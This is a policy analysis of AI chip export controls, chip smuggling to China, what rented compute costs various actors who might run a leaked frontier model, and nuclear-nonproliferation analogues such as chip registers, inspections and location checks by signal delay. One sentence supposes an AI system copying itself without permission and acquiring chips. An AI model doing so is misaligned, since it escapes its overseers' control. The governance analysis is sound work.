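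The government had also shown a few months earlier that it was still willing to restrict models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic switched both models off for every customer in the world because it could not check its users' nationalities in real time. The government lifted the restriction around July 1, after Anthropic strengthened its safeguards, according to *Trump administration reverses restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (The American Bazaar, 2026).

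Anthropic could obey the order because the models ran on servers it could switch off, but nobody could have switched off a leaked copy. Similarly, a license requirement for weights can stop a law-abiding developer from sending a model to a data center abroad, but it would not stop a thief. The 2025 control never took effect, so there is no evidence of how well it would have worked even against developers.

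### How many restricted chips reached China

Estimates of the leakage differ greatly, partly because smuggling is hidden and partly because researchers count different things. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. Smuggling always violated the controls, but renting chips remotely was generally legal until November 2026.

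Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China, reportedly rented Nvidia chips to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and may also have smuggled chips into China. It reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 chips and could not find the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips. Megaspeed denies smuggling any.

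Nvidia might have noticed warning signs earlier. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, relays a New York Times account of Megaspeed, which became an approved Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023. A new Singapore entity had become its owner four days earlier, and three weeks before that the United States had blocked sales to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide. Megaspeed had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Because it was Singaporean on paper, suppliers could still send it billions of dollars' worth of chips without a license.

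In November 2026, The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) reported that equipment at a Chinese site linked to Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, included a GB300 rack, one of Nvidia's most powerful products.

Jensen Huang testified at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that he had probably learned around 2025 that smugglers might be taking Nvidia chips into China. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire calls the answers evasive. Newsweek reported that month that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the export controls, and that a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company.

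In March 2026 the United States charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling AI servers to China. A Bangkok company in that case reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. Grunewald points out that those servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, while all of Thailand has only a few hundred. In Singapore, prosecutors accuse the chief executive of Aperia, an early Nvidia cloud partner, of running a smuggling operation. The executive has pleaded not guilty.

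Individual cases can't show how much AI hardware reaches China in total, so some researchers use trade statistics. Epoch AI estimates from trade data that about $3 billion of AI hardware has reached China through Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues note that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. Most of that gap reflects differences in how trade is recorded rather than smuggling. If a Taiwanese server goes to Malaysia and then to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia, while China records an import from Taiwan because the server was made there. Many servers also contain no restricted chips.

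Better evidence comes from the price of the servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia. Their average declared value was $350,000 to $450,000, far too high for ordinary servers. On this basis, Nanos and colleagues estimate the trade at no less than about $11 billion in 2026. At $400,000 each, that would be 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds eight.

They put the total much higher, estimating that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At the power use assumed earlier, that is about 1.2 million H100s or 600,000 GB200s, somewhat fewer if the figure includes cooling. The estimate relies partly on data that SemiAnalysis sells and that outsiders cannot check. It is also hard to reconcile with only $11 billion of trade in 2026, unless much of the hardware came earlier or by other routes. Nanos and colleagues believe the largest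 flow consists of chips re-exported from the United States.

Another gap in the controls is that they do not forbid selling AI chips to Chinese companies inside the United States. McGuire says Aivres, the US affiliate of the blacklisted Chinese server maker Inspur, was a main supplier to Megaspeed. A Chinese company may also build a data center in the United States and use it from China.

### What China buys legally and makes itself

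Chinese companies also buy chips that US rules permit. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* relays a report that they bought a million chips, all weak enough to comply with the export controls. The 2023 rule set the main limit at a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, less than a third of an H100's. A million such chips could therefore do at most as much arithmetic as 300,000 H100s.

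The H200 policy has added little so far, even though it raised the limit to 21,000. Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since the US government first allowed the sales in December 2025, partly because the Chinese government blocked imports, presumably to protect demand for Chinese chips. It has since relaxed the block, and ByteDance and Tencent have received deliveries. But Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports that most of the licensed chips have to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

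Huawei makes the best-known Chinese AI chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026, around double its 2025 output. That implies around 300,000 in 2025, which is more than Kessler's estimate. A 910C has a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 12,500, about four-fifths of an H100's.

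| Source of chips | Number | Equivalent in H100s, by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips that comply with the limits, one year | 1 million | 300,000 at most |
| Licensed H200s since December 2025 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Huawei's output in 2025, US estimate | 200,000 at most | 160,000 at most |
| Huawei's plan for the 910C in 2026 | 600,000 | 470,000 |
| Restricted Nvidia chips in China, SemiAnalysis | 600,000 to 1.2 million | 1.2 to 1.5 million |

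The rows cover different periods, so they do not add up to a total. TPP also leaves out memory and software, which matter a great deal. Still, if SemiAnalysis is even roughly right, smuggling has brought China more computing power than Huawei would produce in several years at its 2025 rate. For comparison, the 3.4 million GB200s and GB300s that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 are equivalent to at least 8.6 million H100s.

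Huawei has not relied entirely on Chinese-made parts either. The Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2 million processor dies from TSMC through other companies that ordered them on its behalf. Each 910C uses two dies, so that is enough for a million chips. The stricter rules for factories are meant to prevent a repeat. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory, which the United States has restricted since December 2024. If it runs out of foreign dies and memory, it can make only as many chips as its Chinese suppliers can provide parts for.

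### A shortage of compute or a push toward self-sufficiency

Supporters say the export controls keep Chinese developers short of compute. Critics say the controls have forced China to build its own supply chain, which the United States won't be able to cut off.

Some of the best evidence for a shortage comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3.2 model (December 2025) says the model has less world knowledge than the leading closed models because DeepSeek used less compute to train it. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers took up most of the company's compute, while American rivals could devote a great deal of theirs to research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking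 the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

Lack of money could explain part of the gap in compute between Anthropic and its smaller Chinese rivals, but it does not explain the black market. Buyers with enough money and a legal alternative would have little reason to use it. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that the black-market price of a rack of B300s had surged to $2.8 million. Nvidia had meanwhile begun to require that cloud partners abroad have at least 51% non-Chinese business. Grunewald also cites Chinese financing filings about Moonshot AI, which the company disputes. According to the filings, Moonshot rents banned servers inside China from a drone distributor, which got them from a subsidiary of an online liquor retailer.

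Chinese chips can now train large models, which supports the other reading. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a paper from Huawei, describes training a model with 135 billion parameters on 13.2 trillion tokens, using 8,192 of the company's own chips. By the rule of 6, that took about 10^25 operations, a sixth of the compute for the invented model and about a fiftieth of Grok 4's. Huawei had an obvious interest in showing that its chips work. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems, and gone back to Nvidia's for training while using Huawei's for inference.

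More recent signs also suggest that Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia, at least for training. Researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in Chinese AI models, according to Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026). SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train at home and run their models abroad after the November rule. They would then need more good chips inside China, through smuggling, licensed H200 sales or Huawei's production.

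Jensen Huang, the most prominent critic of the controls, called them a failure in May 2025 and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. Huang has a financial interest in this view because Nvidia loses sales under the controls, but Huawei has plausibly gained customers who would otherwise have bought from Nvidia. Those customers help Huawei pay for better chips and find faults in its software. China's block on H200 imports gives some support to Huang's view, because a government that only wanted as much compute as possible would have let the chips in.

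China was trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 export controls, and it set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014. The controls may have sped up this effort, but nobody can measure by how much because we can't observe what China would have done without them. China would probably have continued the effort even if it had been able to buy unlimited chips.

For now, the evidence of a chip shortage in China is stronger than the evidence of a successful replacement. But the shortage may not have delayed Chinese developers much. Compute and methods together improve an estimated 15- to 20-fold a year, as noted earlier. At that rate, if perfect enforcement had halved China's AI compute by removing all the smuggled and rented chips, its developers would have reached the same level about three months later, a small addition to a lag of several months.

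If China's compute only doubled each year afterward, as Huawei planned for its output, while frontier compute grew fivefold, the delay would grow by about four months every year. The critics could still turn out to be right if Chinese factories eventually expand faster than American data centers. The gap would then close, and the United States would have lost the power to widen it again.

### The bills before Congress

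The government can change its export rules quickly, as the reversal on the H200 showed. Members of Congress want to put some of those rules into law, but none of the bills below had been enacted by December 5, 2026.

| Bill | What it would do | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Access Security Act | Treat some remote use of controlled technology as an export | Passed the House 369–22 on January 12, 2026 |
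| AI Overwatch Act | Restrict sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months | McGuire expects it to pass by the end of 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Tighten controls on chipmaking equipment, including a ban on selling China ASML's immersion lithography machines | McGuire expects it to pass by the end of 2026 |

The Remote Access Security Act would give the November rule a firmer legal basis. The rule restricts the renting of chips only indirectly, by controlling their supply to data centers. A law that covered remote access directly would not depend on proving what a supplier knew when it shipped the chips. On December 4, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill among upcoming legislation.

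The MATCH Act would matter most for the argument about self-sufficiency. Immersion machines are the best lithography machines China can still buy, and its factories use them to make advanced chips without EUV. Without new ones, Huawei's suppliers would keep the machines they already have but find it harder to expand. They would also have a stronger reason to develop their own.

China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted alone on remote access, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). Better enforcement may not need a new law. McGuire wants investigators to work with Nvidia and its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers in Southeast Asia. Automatic checks on a chip's location would make that count easier.

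## Which actors the chokepoints stop

The United States designed its export controls to slow one large state. If the hypothetical model leaked, the same chokepoints would also affect people and organizations that export officials never deal with. A chokepoint prevents an actor from achieving an aim if the actor can't get enough chips while the model is still useful for that aim. It causes a delay if the chips arrive late but within that time, and only raises the actor's costs if the actor can get them by paying more.

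### What it costs to rent enough chips

Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median prices in early November 2026 for chips rented without a long-term commitment. A B300 cost $9.32 an hour, so a server with eight of them, which can hold the invented model, cost about $75 an hour. Sixteen H200s cost about the same but generate text much more slowly, and 32 H100s cost $125 an hour.

Renting the B300 server at $75 an hour costs $1,800 a day, or about $650,000 a year. Customers who reserve chips in advance pay around $5 an hour per chip, or about $350,000 a year for the whole server.

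The chips are not always in stock. Sarı could confirm B300 availability for only 10% of the offers, although the other 90% include some whose stock was unknown. But by late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. An oversupply makes renting easier for everyone, including people with a stolen model, because a cloud company with idle servers loses income whenever it turns a customer away.

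### Individuals, criminals and terrorists

A lone individual might own a gaming card, which is far too small to run the hypothetical model, and have perhaps $10,000 to spend. That is enough to rent the B300 server for five and a half days. A good engineer could get the model running in a few days if its design is public, and a less skilled person could have an AI agent do most of the work.

The dangerous individuals are those who need to succeed only once. Two days of computing, as long as the longest attempts in the Firefox experiment, would cost about $3,600 on this server. Preparing that experiment cost more than $100,000, so an individual who had to repeat the preparation would run out of money long before paying for the chips. The price of chips makes a single attempt more expensive, but it prevents an individual from running a long campaign.

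A criminal group can have far more money. The ransomware group Conti, which locked victims' files and demanded payment, took at least $180 million in 2021, according to the blockchain analysis company Chainalysis. It had salaried programmers and knew how to run servers. To attack many victims over a long time, a group like this might want the 1,000 agents that need 300 to 600 chips. At the reserved price, the chips would cost $13 million to $26 million a year, or 7% to 15% of Conti's revenue. Needing chips would add to the group's expenses but wouldn't stop it if the agents brought in more than they cost.

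Conti was unusually large. A group that earns $1 million a year could keep two servers running and have about $300,000 left for everything else. It could attack a few targets at a time, but not a thousand. Either group would also have to hide its purpose from the cloud company, which is harder for an order of 600 chips than for an order of eight.

Terrorist groups usually have less money than the biggest criminal groups, but they can easily afford a single server. The 9/11 Commission reported that al-Qaeda had been spending about $30 million a year and that the September 11 attacks cost $400,000 to $500,000. The amount spent on the attacks would rent the B300 server for seven to nine months. Running 1,000 agents for a year would have taken between 44% and 88% of al-Qaeda's annual budget.

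A terrorist group seldom needs 1,000 agents, though. To kill many people in one attack, it may need only one workable set of instructions and the materials and skill to follow them. The laboratory trials suggest that carrying out the instructions is a serious obstacle for beginners, at least with the models of mid-2025, but withholding chips doesn't make that step any harder.

### Companies and states

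A company with a few dozen chips has the engineers to run the invented model and would use it to sell a product. To serve a million daily users, it would need about 400 chips, which rent for roughly $18 million a year at the reserved price. To serve 50 million, it would need 20,000 chips, at $880 million a year. Few small companies can raise that much, especially for a service that runs on stolen weights when they could legally use Kimi K3.1 Pro instead.

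The company would also have few sources of 20,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Even OpenAI and Anthropic get almost all their compute from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. Epoch AI thinks the leading developers may take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years, which would leave less for smaller customers.

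States differ even more than companies do in how much compute they have. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. All other countries share the remaining 18%. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covers only AI supercomputers, found that the United States had 75% of their performance and China 15%, and that Britain, Germany and Japan now play marginal roles.

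Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count, but this leaves out smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by then. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a total of around 2 million.

A middle-sized state has far more chips than a criminal group but far fewer than a frontier developer. Nvidia's sales figures imply that the world had about 21 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. A state with half a percent of them would have about 100,000. It would want to use the model for its universities, army and intelligence service, and perhaps offer it to its citizens.

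This state can easily run 1,000 agents for its intelligence service. A national service for 50 million people would need the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s, half of the country's total. The government would have to take chips away from other work or wait for new ones, and in places such as Malaysia and Brazil, getting new ones now depends on an American license.

Training is harder still. If the state somehow linked all 100,000 chips, it could repeat the invented model's training run in 17 days and a run the size of Grok 4's in less than five months. The largest run of mid-2026, estimated at 2.5 × 10^27 operations, would take it two years. If the growth trend continued, the largest runs would be 25 times bigger by then, so the state could build a good model but not a frontier one.

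A small state under embargo has fewer options, and is in some ways more like a criminal group. North Korea has stolen billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft, as *Superintelligence Strategy* notes, so it can pay for chips. But it has to find someone willing to break the law to supply them, and a few hundred chips are much easier to smuggle than 100,000.

China has the engineers, data and chips to use the leaked model for anything on a moderate scale. If its 2 million H100-equivalents were in one place, it could finish a run of 2.5 × 10^27 operations in five weeks. But many companies own these chips and use them for other things, so the controls delay China by months. The delay could grow. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% as much by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

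Even China would need the equivalent of about 1.4 million H100s, or 70% of its stock, to let each of its 1.4 billion people ask the invented model ten questions a day. The United States has many more chips, but it also depends on factories in Taiwan. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to a semiconductor supply shock as the United States.

The table shows how withholding or tracking chips would likely affect each actor. It assumes that the weights are public, that the campaign uses 1,000 agents for a year, and that the national service has 50 million daily users. The cost in the last column covers only the final training run.

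| Actor | One harmful task | Sustained campaign | National service | Next frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Chips needed* | *8 to 32* | *300 to 600* | *20,000* | *Several hundred thousand* |
| *Approximate cost* | *$3,600* | *$13–26 million* | *$880 million a year* | *$4.8 billion* |
| Lone individual | Taxes | Prevents | Prevents | Prevents |
| Criminal group | Little effect | Taxes | Prevents | Prevents |
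| Terrorist group | Little effect | Taxes heavily | Prevents | Prevents |
| Company with few chips | Little effect | Taxes | Delays | Prevents |
| Middle-sized state | Little effect | Little effect | Delays | Prevents |
| Great power | Little effect | Little effect | Taxes | Delays |

### Scale of compute and scale of harm

Chokepoints restrain an actor roughly in proportion to the compute it needs. They work better against a company that wants to serve a whole country, or a state that wants to lead in AI, than against someone who wants a single dangerous result. An AI system that ran copies of itself without permission would also need chips, and it could get enough for a few copies much more easily than for many.

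The pattern has exceptions, because some large harms don't take much compute. Renting the 150 chips needed to read a billion private messages a day would cost less than $7 million a year, which almost any state could afford. Exploits are another exception, because attackers can copy them.

There could also be exceptions in the other direction. Suppose a model needed $1 million worth of computation to find a particular dangerous answer. An individual could not pay for that, but al-Qaeda could have, with about 3% of its yearly budget. But the protection would not last long. If the price of a fixed capability falls fivefold a year, the same answer would cost $40,000 after two years and $8,000 after three.

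### Why the nuclear barrier is different

The material barrier to nuclear weapons has been hardest for the smallest actors to overcome. Nine states have these weapons, including North Korea, which is very poor, but no terrorist group has ever built one. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, was interested in nuclear weapons and reportedly looked into mining uranium at a sheep station it had bought in Australia, but nothing came of it. The cult did make the nerve agent sarin, with limited expertise, and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000.

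A nuclear bomb requires a minimum amount of enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing that material takes an industrial plant, and no one rents such plants out. A small group therefore faces nearly the whole barrier before it can do any nuclear damage, whereas a state that already has a plant can make its tenth bomb much more easily than its first. An actor with a copied AI model can get its first answer from one rented server and needs more chips only to get more answers.

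The two barriers also affect middle-sized states differently. Japan or Germany could very probably build a nuclear weapon if it decided to, but a decision alone would not be enough for either to build the next frontier AI model. Their treaties and alliances do more than any lack of material to keep them from building a nuclear weapon.

*Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that small technical facts can decide whether a control works. It quotes the physicist Emilio Segrè, who said the plans for the atomic bomb would have failed if a few nuclear measurements had differed by a factor of two. If bombs had been easier to make, controlling the material would have been far harder, and AI may be getting easier to make and harder to control in the same way.

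### Whether chip controls can stop terrorists

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang disagree with much of this. They want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, and expect this to limit what "rogue actors" (terrorist groups and small pariah states) can do. Sellers would need a license that named the chips and their recipient, owners would report every resale or move, and inspectors would look for missing chips. The chips could also report their location and shut down if someone took them to a forbidden country.

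Their main premise is that compute determines how capable an AI system is. They cite a correlation of more than 95% between the compute used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that a terrorist group could not train its own frontier model, but it is no evidence that the group could not run a copy of someone else's.

The three authors concede that published weights are "irreversibly proliferated", and think that publishing a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower. They therefore propose combining chip controls with better protection of weights, safeguards on AI services, and an international ban on publishing models as capable as expert virologists. Barnett and Scher likewise expect that openly releasing highly capable models would drastically increase the risk from malicious actors.

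After the hypothetical leak, however, the weights are public and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards, so chip controls alone would have to stop a customer who wants one server for two days. Satellites can find an undeclared data center, but this customer would use a declared one. The proposed location check is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is enough to show that a chip is in the right country but not who is renting it. Cloud companies would also have to check their customers and find a way to tell a harmful job from the ordinary ones around it.

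Chip controls would hinder terrorists, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue, if dangerous weights stay secret, because a group would then have to train its own model. The controls could also work after a leak if the harmful result took thousands of chips, or if every company that rents out chips could recognize and refuse the wrong customers. They do little against terrorists if the weights are public, one harmful result is enough, and a few dozen chips are easy to rent. The argument for controls is stronger for small pariah states, which want their own models and large numbers of AI agents and would need many more chips.

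Kembery expects the conditions for chip control to weaken because small models, models hidden from regulators, training spread over many sites and openly published weights make it less useful to watch large data centers. Kembery also describes a "slipstream effect", in which frontier models automate AI research and so reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities. Research run in the biggest data centers would then help make data centers of that size unnecessary for those capabilities. Kembery admits that models may stop shrinking at some unknown limit. If they keep shrinking until a dangerous capability fits on a gaming card, tracking data-center chips will not keep that capability from anyone. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, rented for a median of 72 cents an hour in November 2026.

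## Nuclear nonproliferation tools and their AI counterparts

Many uses of AI still need far more hardware than a gaming card. To control that hardware, governments can copy what they have done for decades to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They count nuclear material, inspect plants, restrict exports, guard stocks, seize smuggled parts, and supply fuel to countries that accept inspections. Sastry and colleagues suggest adapting some of these tools to AI chips, and by late 2026 the US government and Nvidia were trying out several of them.

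### Chips as centrifuges

Only about 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. An enrichment plant raises that share by spinning uranium gas in thousands of centrifuges. Most power reactors use uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90%.

Sastry and colleagues compare training a model to enriching uranium. In this comparison, a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, a data center to an enrichment plant, data to the uranium fed into the plant, and the weights to the enriched uranium. Stealing 25 kilograms of uranium-235 provides enough for about one bomb, but someone who steals a thousand centrifuges can keep enriching more uranium because centrifuges are not used up. Stolen chips can likewise train one model after another until they break or become obsolete.

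Uranium and plutonium give off radiation that port scanners can detect and inspectors can use to work out what a sample contains, but chips give off nothing so distinctive. Uranium's enrichment level also shows roughly what it is for, whereas the same server can read medical scans or write malware.

Released model weights have no nuclear parallel. Someone with drawings of a bomb still has to enrich uranium, but anyone who downloads published weights can skip training, the step that chip controls are best at preventing.

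Chipmaking depends on fewer suppliers than nuclear technology does. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers restrict, while only ASML makes EUV machines.

| Nuclear tool | AI counterpart | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Material accounting | Chip register | Carries over weakened |
| Inspections and satellite images | Data center checks | Carries over weakened |
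| Supplier groups | Allied chip controls | Carries over while China depends on foreign suppliers |
| Interdiction | Anti-smuggling work | Carries over weakened |
| Physical protection | Weight security | Carries over weakened before a leak, fails after it |
| Fuel supply bargains | Supervised access to compute | Carries over weakened for states, fails for small groups |
| End-user checks | Cloud customer checks | Carries over for large orders, mostly fails for small ones |

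### Material accounting and chip registers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It calls its accounting, monitoring and inspections "safeguards". The operator of a plant records everything that comes in and goes out, measures what is left at the end of each period, and works out the difference:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

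In a plant that handles powders or liquids, the result is rarely exactly zero, because some material sticks to the pipes and no measurement is perfect. So inspectors look for a gap that measurement error can't explain.

They also need to know how large a gap would be dangerous. In its 2022 safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. The amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235), or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in less enriched uranium. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, people commonly take the term to mean enough for one Nagasaki-type bomb, and the uranium values have not changed since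 the agency's first glossary in 1980.

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material in powder form. Each chip has a serial number, and advanced ones also contain a secret cryptographic key that can prove their identity. A register could list every chip with its owner and location, but no government has one. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), the US export-control office's shipment records show what a company has received over the years but not what it still has. Only data centers in a special approval program must keep inventories and report them twice a year.

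Avellar and Grunewald propose a central register of chips. Building one would be hard because a chip may pass from Nvidia through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a data center. Tracing resales abroad would also require help from other governments.

### How many missing chips would matter

There is no official significant quantity of chips, but it is possible to calculate one for a particular aim:

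chips that matter = operations needed ÷ operations one chip can do in the time available

Suppose an inspector wants to know whether the missing chips could train a model within a year. At the 4 × 10^14 operations a second assumed earlier, an H100 does 1.26 × 10^22 operations in a year. Training the hypothetical model took 6 × 10^25 operations, so about 4,800 missing H100s could train it in a year. Matching the largest training runs of mid-2026 in the same time would take about 200,000 H100s.

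The table shows how these numbers change. The second and third rows assume that better methods cut the computation needed for an equally good model threefold and tenfold a year, respectively. The fourth assumes that the largest runs keep growing fivefold a year.

| Aim | Now | In 1 year | In 2 years | In 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy of the leaked model | 32 H100s | 32 | 32 | 32 |
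| Train an equally good model, threefold progress | 4,800 | 1,600 | 530 | 180 |
| Train an equally good model, tenfold progress | 4,800 | 480 | 48 | 5 |
| Train a frontier model | 200,000 | 1 million | 5 million | 25 million |
| *For comparison: make one plutonium bomb* | *8 kg* | *8 kg* | *8 kg* | *8 kg* |

The smallest numbers are doubtful because the chips must also hold the model in memory during training. Even so, the number of missing chips needed to reproduce a given dangerous capability falls each year, while the number needed to compete at the frontier rises.

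The amount of plutonium a bomb needs depends on the physics of the chain reaction. A skilled designer needs less than a beginner, but researchers do not cut the amount by two-thirds every year. The IAEA can therefore keep its values unchanged for decades, while the operator of a chip register would have to lower its threshold regularly.

Some known gaps are already much larger than 4,800 chips. Nvidia at first could not find 50,000 chips at Megaspeed. If those chips were as fast as H100s and their holder could link them, they could train the hypothetical model in five weeks. Quartz (2026) reports a supply-chain source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of chips passed through a licensing gap that may have let Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries buy them.

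Ordinary wear would also complicate the accounts. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a company with a million chips would discard 4,500 a year, nearly enough to train the hypothetical model. The IAEA warns that nuclear plant operators may overstate their discards. A dishonest chip owner could likewise report working chips as broken and sell them, so someone would have to check the scrapped chips too.

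### Inspections and satellite images

Nuclear inspectors visit plants to check that the material there matches the accounts. They count items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to monitor items that should not move. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the IAEA collects data from more than 1,400 cameras and 400 radiation and other sensors. Inspectors can also wipe a wall with a cloth and pick up particles of enriched uranium years after they were produced. Satellite images help the agency look for plants that a state has not declared.

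Inspectors of data centers could save time by checking a random sample. If a share f of the chips is missing and the inspector asks to see n of them, then

chance of discovering the gap = 1 − (1 − f)^n

Suppose a data center should have 100,000 chips and 4,800 are gone. An inspector who asks to see 61 chips at random has a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. If only 32 are gone, the inspector has to ask for about 9,000 for the same chance. So a quick inspection can detect the loss of enough chips to train a model, but not the loss of enough to run one. Inspections would also have to become more thorough every year, as fewer chips are needed to train an equally good model. When 530 are enough, the inspector has to check about 560.

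Chips can also be inspected without the inspector traveling. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring owners to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours, which leaves little time to bring a chip back from China. They rate this idea and on-site visits as highly effective, but rate video inspections lower, partly because AI can now fake live video.

Smugglers can also fool visiting inspectors. In the Super Micro case, US prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working dummy servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. The IAEA's glossary describes a similar trick with dummy fuel assemblies. A nuclear inspector can expose a dummy with a radiation detector, while a chip inspector would have to switch on the server and authenticate its chips.

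Even an accurate count does not show what the chips are computing. *An International Agreement* proposes continuous monitoring of large declared sites, with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. It also suggests slowing the links between chips so that a site could run models for users but not train a large one, since training requires much more communication between chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats power monitoring as the counterpart of the IAEA's environmental samples. The match is loose because power use has to be measured during training, while uranium particles can still be found on a wall afterward. Sastry and colleagues think that, with current methods, monitoring the computations themselves is probably too intrusive for an international agreement because it could reveal secrets.

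Before the 1990s the IAEA concentrated on the sites that states had declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons program. It now considers a state's nuclear activities as a whole, and the Additional Protocol, drawn up in 1997, gives it more information and access. To find undeclared data centers, AI inspectors would also need satellite images, electricity records and intelligence, but these are better at detecting a site with 100,000 chips than one with 600.

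No international body inspects data centers, and an inspectorate modeled on the IAEA might miss the most important ones. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that the five recognized nuclear-weapon states, which include the United States and China, accept safeguards voluntarily and only at selected facilities. An AI agreement with the same exception would leave more than four-fifths of the world's AI compute outside routine inspection.

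### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip could also help prove its location. GPS is a poor choice because its signals often do not reach the inside of a data center. They are also easy to fake, with equipment that costs as little as $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study by the American policy institute IAPS. IAPS prefers to measure signal delay. A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random message. The chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the landmark times the reply.

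Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers in a millisecond, so

maximum distance in kilometers = 200 × one-way time in milliseconds

Suppose a landmark in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in Malaysia after 5 milliseconds. The signal took at most 2.5 milliseconds each way. Signals travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond through fiber, so the chip is no more than 500 kilometers away. Even with a perfect radio link, at 300 kilometers per millisecond, it would have to be within 750 kilometers. The chip therefore can't be on the Chinese island of Hainan, which is about 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, a round trip of at least 20 milliseconds through fiber.

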